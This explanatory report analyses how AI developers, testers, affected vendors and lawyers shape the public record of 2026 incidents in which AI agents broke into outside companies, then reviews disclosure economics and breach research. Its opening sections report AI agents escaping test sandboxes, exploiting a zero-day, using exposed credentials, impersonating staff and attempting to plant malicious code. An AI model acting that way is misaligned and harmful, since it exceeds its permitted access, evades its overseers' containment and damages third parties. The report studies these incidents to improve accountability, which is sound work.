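# How Downstream Vendors' Incentives Distort the Public Record of AI-Caused Security Incidents

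## The parties to an AI-caused security incident and the record they leave

An AI-caused security incident is an event in which an AI system's own actions gave it unauthorised access to a computer system, or harmed one, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition excludes criminals' use of AI to write better scam emails. The law firm Lewis Silkin likewise distinguishes attacks that people carry out with AI's help from incidents that the model or agent itself causes.

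Such incidents came to wide public notice in July 2026. On July 21 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its files and found three break-ins. Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, followed in early August. Most of what outsiders can learn about these cases originally came from organisations that had a part in them. This section describes who tells the public when an AI system breaks into a company, and what each of them has at stake.

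A sandbox is a test environment isolated from the internet and from the rest of a company's network. A zero-day is a software flaw that a person or AI system exploits before the software's maker knows about it. Self-hosted software runs on the customer's own machines instead of the maker's cloud. As OpenAI explained in its technical report, the models in the July case left their sandbox through a zero-day in the company's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program for storing and fetching software packages.

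### Who holds which evidence

The AI developer is the company that built the AI system, and in most of the 2026 cases it was also running the system. It holds the transcripts, which log the instructions a model received, the reasoning it wrote out and the commands it issued. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported a review of 141,006 test runs. That review missed a batch that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic later described a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. The analyst firm Forrester warned that without such records, investigators have to reconstruct intent "from infrastructure crumbs".

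Outsiders see transcripts when the developer gives them access. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them, according to Redwood Research.

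A developer has reason to play down an incident because it has to answer for what its agents did, but it also sells capable models and benefits from making them look powerful. In its first post, OpenAI wrote of "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which acknowledged the incident and also slightly promoted its models. Developers also pay attention to how their incidents compare with those of competitors. Anthropic ended its July post with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

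The testing contractor is an outside firm that builds or runs a model's test environment, and it knows how that environment was set up and what its network logs contain. The most important contractor here is Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during its tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's income comes from AI developers, and its public account reflects this. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said it had timed its account to follow the public comments of "all relevant customers". It also said that the website its tests had affected "lacked several common security practices". The site's owner is badly placed to reply because neither Irregular nor Anthropic has named it.

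AISI, a public body, does similar work but depends on the developers in a different way. Its *Incident Report* explains that staff can switch off a model's safety filters because AISI is a trusted testing partner.

A downstream vendor is a company whose product, platform or accounts were affected by an AI system it did not build or run. It may have had no dealings with the developer. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch tells company boards that every organisation is at risk, especially one with information that could help an AI system reach its objective. Hugging Face fits that description, because OpenAI's agents had inferred it might store answers to their test. One victim in Anthropic's review merely had a web address that matched the name of a fictional target.

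Vendors that run platforms have server logs, while vendors that make software have the product code and know how to fix it. JFrog had the code for Artifactory, but the copy that the agents broke into was on OpenAI's machines, and so were the traces of the break-in. Other vendors have logs but don't know that they contain evidence of an intrusion. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July post by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Until a victim starts looking, only the AI developer can report what happened. A vendor mainly risks losing the trust of its customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

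Those customers are the fourth party, and they usually know the least, because they have only the history of their own accounts and whatever the vendor tells them. Yet some of the damage happens to them. In July the agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agents also reached an asset belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. A vendor's account can also present the customer as the one at fault. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that the customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code. The programmer Willison (2026) preserved that statement in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

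One company can play several of these parts at once. On July 17, a day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI says, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so each company held part of the evidence.

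### The incidents of 2026

The cases in the table differ most in the last column. Meta confirmed its incident after a press report and, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), attributed it to an error by its testing partner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was the target and published the facts in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

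| Dates | AI system and tester | What happened | Affected party named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8–13; Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | OpenAI models, tested by OpenAI | Agents left a sandbox through a zero-day and broke into Hugging Face | Yes: Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal. OpenAI masks one more platform as "Organization 1" |
| January, and April onwards; Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30 and a fourth later | Claude models, in tests that Irregular built | Models with unintended internet access broke into real organisations' systems | No |
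| Meta disclosed on August 5 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, in tests with Irregular | The model exploited a flaw in another company's systems | No |
| July 25–28; AISI disclosed by August 5 | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by AISI | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions online, including an attempt to plant malicious code | GitHub only |
| October | Agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs | Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data | Yes, Epoch AI named itself |

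By the strict definition, the October case is an attempt. The list is also incomplete. Willison has logged other cases, including Google's Gemini entering three companies' systems in May and activity by OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's websites, which the Wikimedia Foundation found after searching for it. Even US Senator Blunt Rochester, writing to Mark Zuckerberg for answers, could only call Meta's victim "an undisclosed third-party organization" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

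### The channels and who controls them

The public record is everything outsiders can consult about an incident, and in these cases much of it consists of company posts. The company decides when to publish a post, what to include and whether to revise it. OpenAI did not name the flawed software in its July 21 post, but named it in an update a week later. Hugging Face had mentioned only an unspecified package proxy, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so readers had to piece together the whole chain of events from several companies' accounts.

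Software makers also publish security advisories, which tell customers which versions to replace. Each flaw normally also gets a CVE record, a public catalogue entry with a number and a description, and the maker often supplies the description. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), a Spanish cybersecurity institute's page for one such entry, is typical. It describes a flaw in self-hosted Artifactory before version 7.133.11, which checked who had signed an access token but not what the token permitted, and gives a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. A customer can learn from this that it is time to update, but not whether anyone had used the flaw or against whom. Government agencies sometimes connect a flaw to its use. The Dutch cyber security centre's advisory, NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), lists OpenAI's post alongside JFrog's release notes in its references.

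Only companies that sell shares or other securities to the public, such as the Nasdaq-listed JFrog, make securities filings. The company drafts the filing, but the law limits what it may leave out. The legal test is materiality, which means whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important.

The public sees notices to regulators and customers only if somebody publishes them. The sender chooses the wording, subject to any legal or contractual requirements. JFrog said it had notified its self-hosted customers, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. A reader of that report can learn that a notice went out without seeing the notice itself.

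Reporters control what they print but need people who will talk. Mann's sources for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* were people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model had made changes inside the other company's systems. Operators of AI incident databases, the public collections of reported AI harms, control the entries but depend on what others have already published. The OECD uses software to write the summary, as shown by the "AI generated" label on its *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026).

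A few contributions come from people with no part in the incident. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a public service that scans web addresses. It reports agent activity going back to at least March 6, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and links some of it to OpenAI's agents. The researchers needed no company's permission, but they had no transcripts, so they had to grade their evidence by how confident they were in it.

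### Withholding, delay, narrowing and reframing

Interested parties can distort the record in four ways, and each takes different evidence to prove.

Withholding means not disclosing an incident that one knows about, so a critic has to show that the company knew. This is easy to show for Google. According to Willison, it knew in July about Gemini's three break-ins but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's reason was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it found it was in a real company's systems. One can accept that reason and still call it withholding. The attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of code, is less clear. Outside researchers revealed it in September, four months after it began, and called it "undisclosed". Whether OpenAI withheld it depends on when its staff understood what had happened.

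Delay is the time between discovering an incident and telling people about it. Anthropic was quick to disclose its first three cases, which it identified by July 24, reported to the victims on July 27 and published on July 30. Its fourth case dates from January, but staff only found it in August, so those seven months were a failure of detection rather than delay. Anthropic has since said that its wish to disclose promptly limited its first analysis.

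Reframing means disclosing an incident while changing what it appears to be about. Narrowing is reframing that makes the incident's scope look smaller. For example, Irregular wrote that it had "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Its customers are the AI developers, not the companies that the models broke into, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that nobody's systems were breached. Irregular did describe the break-in elsewhere in the same post, down to the production database.

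Reframing of cause is the hardest to judge, because an incident usually has several causes and a company can pick one. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's conduct. After studying the transcripts longer, Anthropic retracted much of that judgment and reported that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A company can also shift the lesson. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* emphasizes the speed of the repair in its title, but a customer might have been more interested in the flaw.

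A defensive statement can still be true. Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular, which has since acknowledged that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in its environments. Modal pointed to its customer's open endpoint, and OpenAI, drawing on its agents' records, agrees that the endpoint required no login.

Calling a statement a distortion therefore requires a second source with its own evidence. Such sources are hard to find because the parties talk to each other. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and helped JFrog reproduce the flaws. It also quoted Modal when it reported that Modal's platform had not been compromised.

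## Why an affected vendor tells less, or tells it differently

A vendor that discovers an AI agent has been in its systems can publish what it knows, publish a flattering version, or keep quiet. Accounting researchers have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, because companies face it whenever they have bad news that investors cannot see. The researchers developed their theory to explain share prices, but much of it also applies to customers.

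### The decision as an inequality

Let D be what the vendor expects to lose by disclosing: departing customers, legal fees, staff time and perhaps a lower share price. Let F be what it would lose if it kept quiet and somebody else revealed the incident, and let p be the probability of that happening. A vendor that cares only about money discloses when

D < p × F

In an example with invented numbers, disclosing an incident would cost a vendor $2 million, and being exposed after staying silent would cost it $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, silence costs $0.5 million on average, so the vendor keeps quiet. Disclosure and silence cost the same on average when the chance of exposure is 20 percent.

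F includes most of D, because customers also leave and sue a vendor when somebody else exposes the incident. The rest of F is the added penalty for having hidden it, $8 million in the example. Without that penalty, F would equal D, and silence would always be cheaper because p is below 1. The vendor's choice therefore depends heavily on how severely customers and courts punish concealment.

Lawsuits make both disclosing an attack and hiding one more expensive. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the researchers Amir, Levi and Livne, says that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial. The researchers suspect that the real reason is litigation, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. But they also found that companies that disclosed attacks were more likely to be in high-tech industries, which they treated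 as the most exposed to lawsuits. For those companies, getting caught hiding an attack may cost more than admitting it.

A legal duty to disclose changes a vendor's incentives, but the vendor still weighs whether to comply. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure even when the law penalises them for silence.

### Why silence should unravel, and why it often doesn't

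In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each argued that companies would end up disclosing what they know even if no law required it. Suppose customers know that five vendors had incidents causing $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million of damage, but not which vendor had which incident. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, $30 million, for each. The two least damaged vendors therefore gain by publishing. That raises the average among the silent vendors to $40 million, so the $30 million vendor publishes, and then the $40 million one. Customers can then infer that the last vendor's incident caused $50 million of damage. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the argument requires that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the company has something to disclose.

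Outsiders rarely know whether a vendor has learned of an AI-caused incident. In a model that Dye published in 1985 and Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, outsiders cannot tell a company that is hiding bad news from one that has no news. The more likely they think it is that the company has no news, the more bad news it can hide. Suppose that news about a vendor's security could put its value anywhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If outsiders think there is a 90 percent chance that the vendor has learned nothing, Jung and Kwon's equation implies that it will hide any news that puts its value below about 49. The cut-off falls to about 41 at 50 percent and to about 24 at 10 percent.

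Affected vendors are often unaware of an intrusion, as the first two victims that Anthropic reached were, so ignorance is very plausible. A vendor that did notice can keep quiet and look just like one that didn't.

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the other condition, that disclosure is free. If the scale still runs from 0 to 100 and everyone knows that the vendor has news, but disclosure costs 10, vendors worth less than 20 stay silent. Their average value is 10, which is what a vendor worth 20 would have left after paying to disclose. The cost may be the expense of proving a statement, or harm from what regulators, customers or competitors do with it.

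Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that Verrecchia's and Dye's explanations are both special cases of one model, in which each company has a disclosure cost that only it knows. If the cost is the same for every company, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, because having no information to disclose is equivalent to having an infinite cost. They also show that a company may disclose even when doing so is costly, particularly where very bad outcomes are frequent, because investors may assume something so bad about a silent company that it prefers to bear the cost. When they fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found more voluntarily disclosed bad news than a single fixed cost would explain, so one cannot assume that a vendor with bad news will hide it.

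### When the AI developer has logs too

The attacker in an ordinary break-in has the other record of what happened and seldom publishes it. When an AI causes the incident, its developer has transcripts and may have its own reasons to disclose. That raises p by an amount that depends mostly on whether the developer names the vendor. With the invented costs from above, which the table uses, disclosure is worthwhile for the vendor once silence costs more than $2 million on average.

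| What the developer does | Chance of exposure (invented) | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 5% | $0.5 million | Silence |
| Publishes without the vendor's name | 10% | $1 million | Silence |
| Omits the name but gives revealing details | 30% | $3 million | Disclosure |
| Names the vendor | 100% | $10 million | Disclosure |

Once a developer names an affected vendor, that vendor also can't plausibly claim that it didn't know about the break-in. If the developer writes that it has told three organisations about break-ins without naming them, readers know that three organisations have something to disclose but not which three, so each vendor still looks as if it probably has no news. The model therefore predicts that vendors will stay silent while they are unnamed.

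A named vendor can no longer stay silent, but it can still lower D by choosing its words. The accounting models do not cover this, because they assume that whatever a company discloses is true and complete. Extending them takes some guesswork. A vendor has reason to be careful about anything the developer's transcripts could contradict, such as which commands the agent ran and when. It has more freedom with facts that only it knows, such as how long a weakness had existed, whether anyone had warned about it, and whether alarms went off. If named vendors reframe incidents, they probably do so with these facts.

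The July intrusion is a small example. According to a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI's agent used one account at each of four outside services: one as a relay and staging point, one to store data, and two that it only read from. Of the four services, the alert names only Modal, which pointed to its customer's open endpoint as the cause. The model predicts this kind of statement about cause, but OpenAI's records support it. The other three services may have kept quiet because they had little to report.

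Some vendors don't fit this prediction. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible, and Epoch AI published the attempts on its own website. Bertomeu and colleagues' framework allows for such cases because the cost of disclosure can be negative, which could happen if a company gains from a reputation for openness. But if many unnamed vendors came forward like this, the prediction would be wrong. Counting them is hard because outsiders usually learn that an unnamed vendor exists only when the developer mentions it.

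Theorists also disagree about whether a higher chance of exposure makes companies more open. *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020) models a company whose news a third party, such as a stock analyst, may also discover and publish. In the model, companies disclose less if the third party mostly finds things they already know, because investors take silence from both as a sign that there was nothing to find. Something similar could happen with AI developers. Once they have a reputation for thorough reviews, a vendor that does not appear in their posts will look unharmed, even if the developer merely left out its name.

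In the same model by Frenkel and colleagues, the third party still improves public information overall. But it publishes whatever it finds, whereas an AI developer has a stake in how the incident is described.

Frenkel and colleagues then add a penalty for a company that keeps quiet when the third party publishes. If g is the chance that the third party publishes what the company knows, the company weights the penalty by g/(1 − g) in its decision. The weight is one ninth at a 10 percent chance, 1 at 50 percent, and 9 at 90 percent. The penalty makes companies disclose more, though never everything. As more companies disclose, investors have less reason to think that a silent one is hiding something, and the penalty shrinks.

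*Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) reports the opposite result, that a seller discloses less often when either the damages for withholding information or the chance of getting caught goes up. The earlier version, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015), considers a seller who must pay buyers a multiple of what they overpaid if an investigator discovers that he withheld information. If he has a one in four chance of getting caught and the damages are twice the overpayment, he expects to pay back 50 cents for every dollar he gained, so silence is still profitable. Buyers also pay more for a silent seller's asset because they expect some compensation, which makes silence even more attractive.

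The penalty in Dye's model goes to the buyers, who take it into account in the price, while in Frenkel and colleagues' model it is only a loss to the company. Frenkel and colleagues' version seems to fit most of what a vendor fears better, because a vendor that loses customers' trust compensates nobody. Dye's may fit shareholder lawsuits, where investors recover some of their money. Amir, Levi and Livne's data are consistent with Frenkel and colleagues' version, since companies that disclosed attacks had more analysts following them than companies that hid attacks. This is a correlation, though, and bigger or better-run companies may simply attract more analysts.

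### When the AI developer is a customer or partner

A vendor may also want the developer's business. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face when its agents broke in, and JFrog sells to AI laboratories. Criticising a customer puts revenue at risk, which raises D for a frank account. The developer also has something to lose, because the vendor could publish its own version of events, so both may prefer an agreed account.

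The July announcement about Hugging Face, which Lowenstein Sandler cites, had a friendly title beginning "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident". A reader who saw only the title might not guess that one company's agents had broken into the other's systems. But the two companies did cooperate on the investigation, and the title alone is no evidence that either softened its findings.

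### Lawyers and the missing report

The evidence about lawyers is better. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to breaches. The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Participants afterwards received a summary to check.

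A breached company often has its law firm hire the investigators, hoping to keep the findings from people who sue it later. Outside lawyers directed 49 percent of the investigations that the security firm CrowdStrike carried out in 2020. Under US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for expected litigation. Both can extend to a security firm that assists the lawyer.

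Having a law firm oversee a breach investigation does not reliably keep the report from plaintiffs. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of 100 million Capital One customers, the bank's law firm oversaw an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the people suing it. The court held that the report had been prepared to meet business needs, noting that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant and had circulated the findings among technical and management staff.

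Many lawyers concluded that it was safer to have no written report. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged one, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about three quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most a quarter did afterward. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5 percent of cases had a formal report, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups".

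Lawyers also edit the reports that do get written. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Investigators have reason to give way because law firms bring them repeat business, and one admitted being far more afraid of the lawyers than of the breached client. A vendor that depends on AI developers for revenue might similarly fear those developers.

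These habits affect the public record even if nobody lies. A company cannot later publish an analysis that its investigators never wrote, and outsiders will struggle to prove what it knew if it learned everything by phone. The surviving documents are also a skewed sample, because lawyers were more willing to commission a report when an attack had succeeded despite strong security than when the security was terrible. In an AI-caused incident, the developer's transcripts may therefore be much more detailed than anything the vendor has, making the developer's account hard to challenge.

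The lawyers have a reasonable defence. Early theories about a breach are often wrong, and a written mistake can do lasting damage. In one case, a chief executive believed the attackers had come in through the IT director's computer until timestamps showed that the incident began before anyone compromised that machine. Schwarcz and colleagues also acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. All their interviews predate the 2026 incidents.

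### Insurers and contracts

Insurers mainly influence disclosure through their choice of lawyers. Many cyber insurance policies list an emergency number that connects the customer to a law firm. Lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to tell investigators not to write a final report.

Even insurers virtually never receive written findings, according to Schwarcz and colleagues, because lawyers fear that sharing anything in writing will forfeit privilege. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take screenshots. Insurers tolerate this because they may have to pay for a lawsuit too, and because demanding reports could lose them customers. Some had begun to resist. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and another had drafted a policy requiring customers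 to hand over every report their contractors produced. Schwarcz and colleagues do not describe insurers forbidding public statements.

Contracts between companies can require a breached supplier to notify its business partners, sometimes by a deadline. The supplier's lawyers have usually responded with a confidential oral update that gives only basic facts. A partner may therefore know about an incident but have nothing it can show or repeat to anyone else. Some contracts don't require notice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their cloud and AI suppliers must tell them about incidents that start elsewhere on a shared platform and then affect the companies.

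But contracts can also force companies to share information. Card industry rules require an approved investigator to examine breaches of payment card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran this investigation alongside a second one supervised by its lawyers. It accepted that plaintiffs could see the findings of the card industry investigation, but successfully claimed legal privilege for the second one.

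### The incentive to blame an extraordinary attacker

The pressures described so far mostly favour saying less, but a vendor may want to say more about how formidable the attacker was. Customers and courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions. A vendor can more easily defend itself if the intruder was an AI system of unprecedented ability, which perhaps no reasonable precaution would have stopped, than if the agent used a password that someone had left on a public website.

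A good excuse lowers D, the cost of disclosure, in the inequality. Suppose blaming an extraordinary AI attacker cuts the invented figure for D from $2 million to $0.8 million. The vendor will now disclose once the chance of exposure passes 8 percent, instead of 20 percent. Vendors with such an excuse should therefore disclose more often than vendors that made an embarrassing mistake. The public would hear too much about extraordinary AI attackers even if every published account were accurate. Lawyers' greater willingness to document breaches of well-defended companies would add to the effect.

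Security companies gain from alarm as well. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that security firms exaggerated the risks in their assessments to win more work, and one described reports that were "RED RED RED RED". Those assessments came before any breach and had nothing to do with AI, and the lawyers had their own motive for wanting milder language. It is still reasonable to expect similar salesmanship about AI agents. Law firms sell advice on the subject too, and Lowenstein Sandler's alert ends by directing readers to the firm's AI governance service.

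Evidence that a vendor has exaggerated AI's role to excuse its own security is harder to find, and none of these interviews addressed the question. The incentive still matters because the developer, which would normally want to correct a vendor that blamed it unfairly, may not do so. A developer that wants its models to look powerful may not object to the claim that its agent was unstoppable. If criminals ran a model on their own machines, there may be no developer with transcripts to check the vendor's story against.

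The best test is what the agent had to do at each step. In July, exploiting the Artifactory zero-day took real skill, but an ordinary attacker could have used the open endpoint at Modal.

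## What breach research has measured about withholding, delay and wording

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on ordinary data breaches. They mostly study publicly traded US companies, because share prices and mandatory filings provide measurable data. Breaches that companies successfully hide are missing from that data, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as share sales by managers or stolen data for sale online.

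### Attacks that companies kept quiet about

In a 2018 study, the basis for their CLS Blue Sky Blog post on under-reporting, Amir, Levi and Livne sorted 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015 by who revealed them. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time. In 47 cases customers, hackers or other outsiders revealed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. In the remaining 86 cases outsiders revealed the attack and the company either called it immaterial or ignored the reports.

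The researchers then compared each company's share price with the market after the news came out. They also used a severity score and the company's own estimate of the damage, if it had published one.

| Measure | Company disclosed | Company withheld, outsiders revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Share price after three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price after a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity score, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
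| Company's damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% | 1.81% |

All four measures suggest that companies hid their worse attacks, but the share prices are the strongest evidence. Only 32 of the attacks in the table had a damage estimate. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance alone would produce gaps in severity or damage this large about one time in ten.

Amir, Levi and Livne also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose. Investors who think that a silent company may be hiding an attack already pay less for its shares. The discount equals the chance that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from a hidden one. Silence pays only while this discount is smaller than the fall that disclosure would cause, so at the manager's cut-off the two are equal:

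cut-off loss = chance of hiding × average hidden loss

The average hidden loss in the data is 3.56 percent. Nobody can observe the cut-off, so the estimate assumes that disclosed losses fall evenly between zero and the cut-off. That makes the cut-off twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44 percent. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40 percent, so managers disclose once investors see roughly a 40 percent chance that the company is hiding something. The estimate is rough, as using three-day share prices gives 45 percent and using the companies' own damage estimates gives 69 percent. Without the assumption that disclosed losses are evenly spread, the monthly figures show only that the probability is at least 20 percent.

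The inequality in the previous section compares two costs of the same incident, but here the 0.7 percent comes from milder attacks than the 3.6 percent. Dividing 0.7 by 3.6, which gives about 19 percent, may therefore not give the chance of exposure at which disclosure becomes the cheaper choice. Suppose a mild attack would cost one company 0.7 percent of its value if disclosed and 1.2 percent if exposed, and a severe attack would cost another 2.6 percent if disclosed and 3.6 percent if exposed. The break-even chance is 58 percent for the first company and 72 percent for the second. The 1.2 and 2.6 are invented, but they show how 19 percent could be wrong for both companies.

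No one knows how much of the 3.6 percent was a penalty for concealment. If none of it was, disclosing the same attacks would also have cost 3.6 percent, and silence would have been cheaper unless exposure was certain. If 1.6 points were a penalty, disclosure would have cost 2 percent, and silence would have been cheaper only if the chance of exposure was below 56 percent.

The evidence that withholding an attack carries a penalty is mixed. Among attacks with similar damage estimates, companies' share prices fell a further 2.3 percent over three days when the attack had been withheld. Longer delays also seemed to increase the loss. When outsiders revealed an attack more than two weeks after the company learned of it, the shares fell by 4.83 percent over the following month, compared with 1.30 percent when outsiders revealed it sooner.

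But companies that hide attacks may differ from other companies in ways that also affect their share prices. To allow for this, Amir, Levi and Livne relied on laws in some US states that require companies to report certain breaches to the state's attorney general. Such a law should affect whether a company hides an attack but not how bad the attack is. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8 percent of attacks, compared with 19.0 percent for companies incorporated elsewhere. When the researchers used this difference to isolate the effect of hiding an attack, the penalty disappeared, and they concluded that withholding does not by itself lower the share price. Shareholders may therefore punish concealment less than the theory requires. A vendor's customers might still punish it, but share prices are a poor measure of whether they do.

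The study's main weakness is that all 47 withheld attacks eventually became public. Attacks that stayed secret could be milder, so nobody noticed them, or worse, so the company worked harder to hide them.

Managers may also have personal reasons to withhold attacks. Companies whose top executives had above-median stakes in the business withheld 33 percent of their attacks, while the others withheld 23 percent. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required them to report.

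Share prices rose by an average of 0.27 percent after the 86 attacks that companies played down, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors seem to have agreed that most of these attacks didn't matter much, which is a reason not to be too suspicious of companies that play down attacks. Share prices measure harm to shareholders, though, and an attack that is trivial for a large company can be serious for the customers whose data it exposed.

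### How much stays hidden

Security companies publish much larger numbers, but these are less reliable. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post compares about 300 attacks that listed companies disclosed with the more than 20,000 breaches that Verizon reported for the US private sector over the same period. Verizon sells breach investigations, and most private-sector companies don't have to file reports for shareholders, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure how many attacks listed companies hid.

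*The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful attempt. It counts offers to sell data belonging to companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2020 to early 2025. The offers appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with special software and where criminals advertise stolen data. In the 24 weeks before a company disclosed a breach, such offers were about 36 percent more common. Sustained surges in offers that no disclosure followed, which the researchers call "shadow breaches", were as common as disclosed breaches.

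If every shadow breach were real, companies would be disclosing only about half of the breaches that this method can detect. Some are probably not real, because sellers also advertise old or invented data. Others may involve passwords stolen from a customer's infected computer, a theft the company might never learn about. Two of the five authors work for Cyber Intelligence House, which supplied the data and sells it to companies. However, share prices tended to fall after shadow breaches, which suggests that at least some were real.

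Companies may also stay silent about a shadow breach because they do not know it happened. Companies that told investors they monitored the dark web were more likely to disclose breaches, perhaps because they were more likely to notice them. That fits the theory in which outsiders cannot tell a company hiding bad news from one that has none. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both monitor more and disclose more, and Brau and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

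### Delay and the date of discovery

Brau and colleagues examined 977 breaches that companies disclosed between 2019 and 2025, and found that the company gave the date it first knew of the breach in only 385 cases. Those companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 days to disclose it. Without a discovery date, an outsider cannot tell how much of a delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure.

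Attackers who broke into the file-transfer service MOVEit obtained data from 30 companies on the New York Stock Exchange at the same time. The first of them disclosed the breach four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year. Since all 30 had the same starting date, the differences must come from when each company found out and what it then decided to do. As in many AI-caused incidents, the attackers got in through another company's product.

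Even a published discovery date may be wrong. State laws often set a deadline that runs from discovery, so a company can gain time by reporting a later date. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, examined 250 material incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They could not observe when managers found out, so they tracked managers' sales of company shares for 45 trading days on either side of the reported date.

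Managers' stock sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery of a breach and then returned to normal. Extra sales came before 24 percent of the incidents and averaged about $1 million. Managers who sold avoided a loss of 4.8 percent over the next 180 days. Similar companies in the same industries that had never had an incident showed no comparable rise, so a general market movement is an unlikely explanation. Some managers apparently knew about a breach before the date their company gave for its discovery.

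Lin and She found the pattern more often where

- internal controls were weak,
- the risk of a lawsuit was low,
- the incident was severe, or
- the company faced a deadline for disclosure.

The suspicious companies also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail. Extra time lets a company announce the problem and the solution together. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* reports in its abstract that this softens the market's reaction. Delay can also protect customers, because announcing a weakness before fixing it may attract more attackers.

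The 24 percent can include companies that did not lie, because managers sell shares for many reasons, and some may have acted on a suspicion that their security staff had not yet confirmed. A company that then reported the date of confirmation would have a defensible date, even though its managers' trades might be improper. Lin and She call their evidence "suggestive". Still, deadlines give companies a reason to move the date from which the deadline is counted. The US rule requires listed companies to report a material incident within four business days of judging it material, a date that the company also controls.

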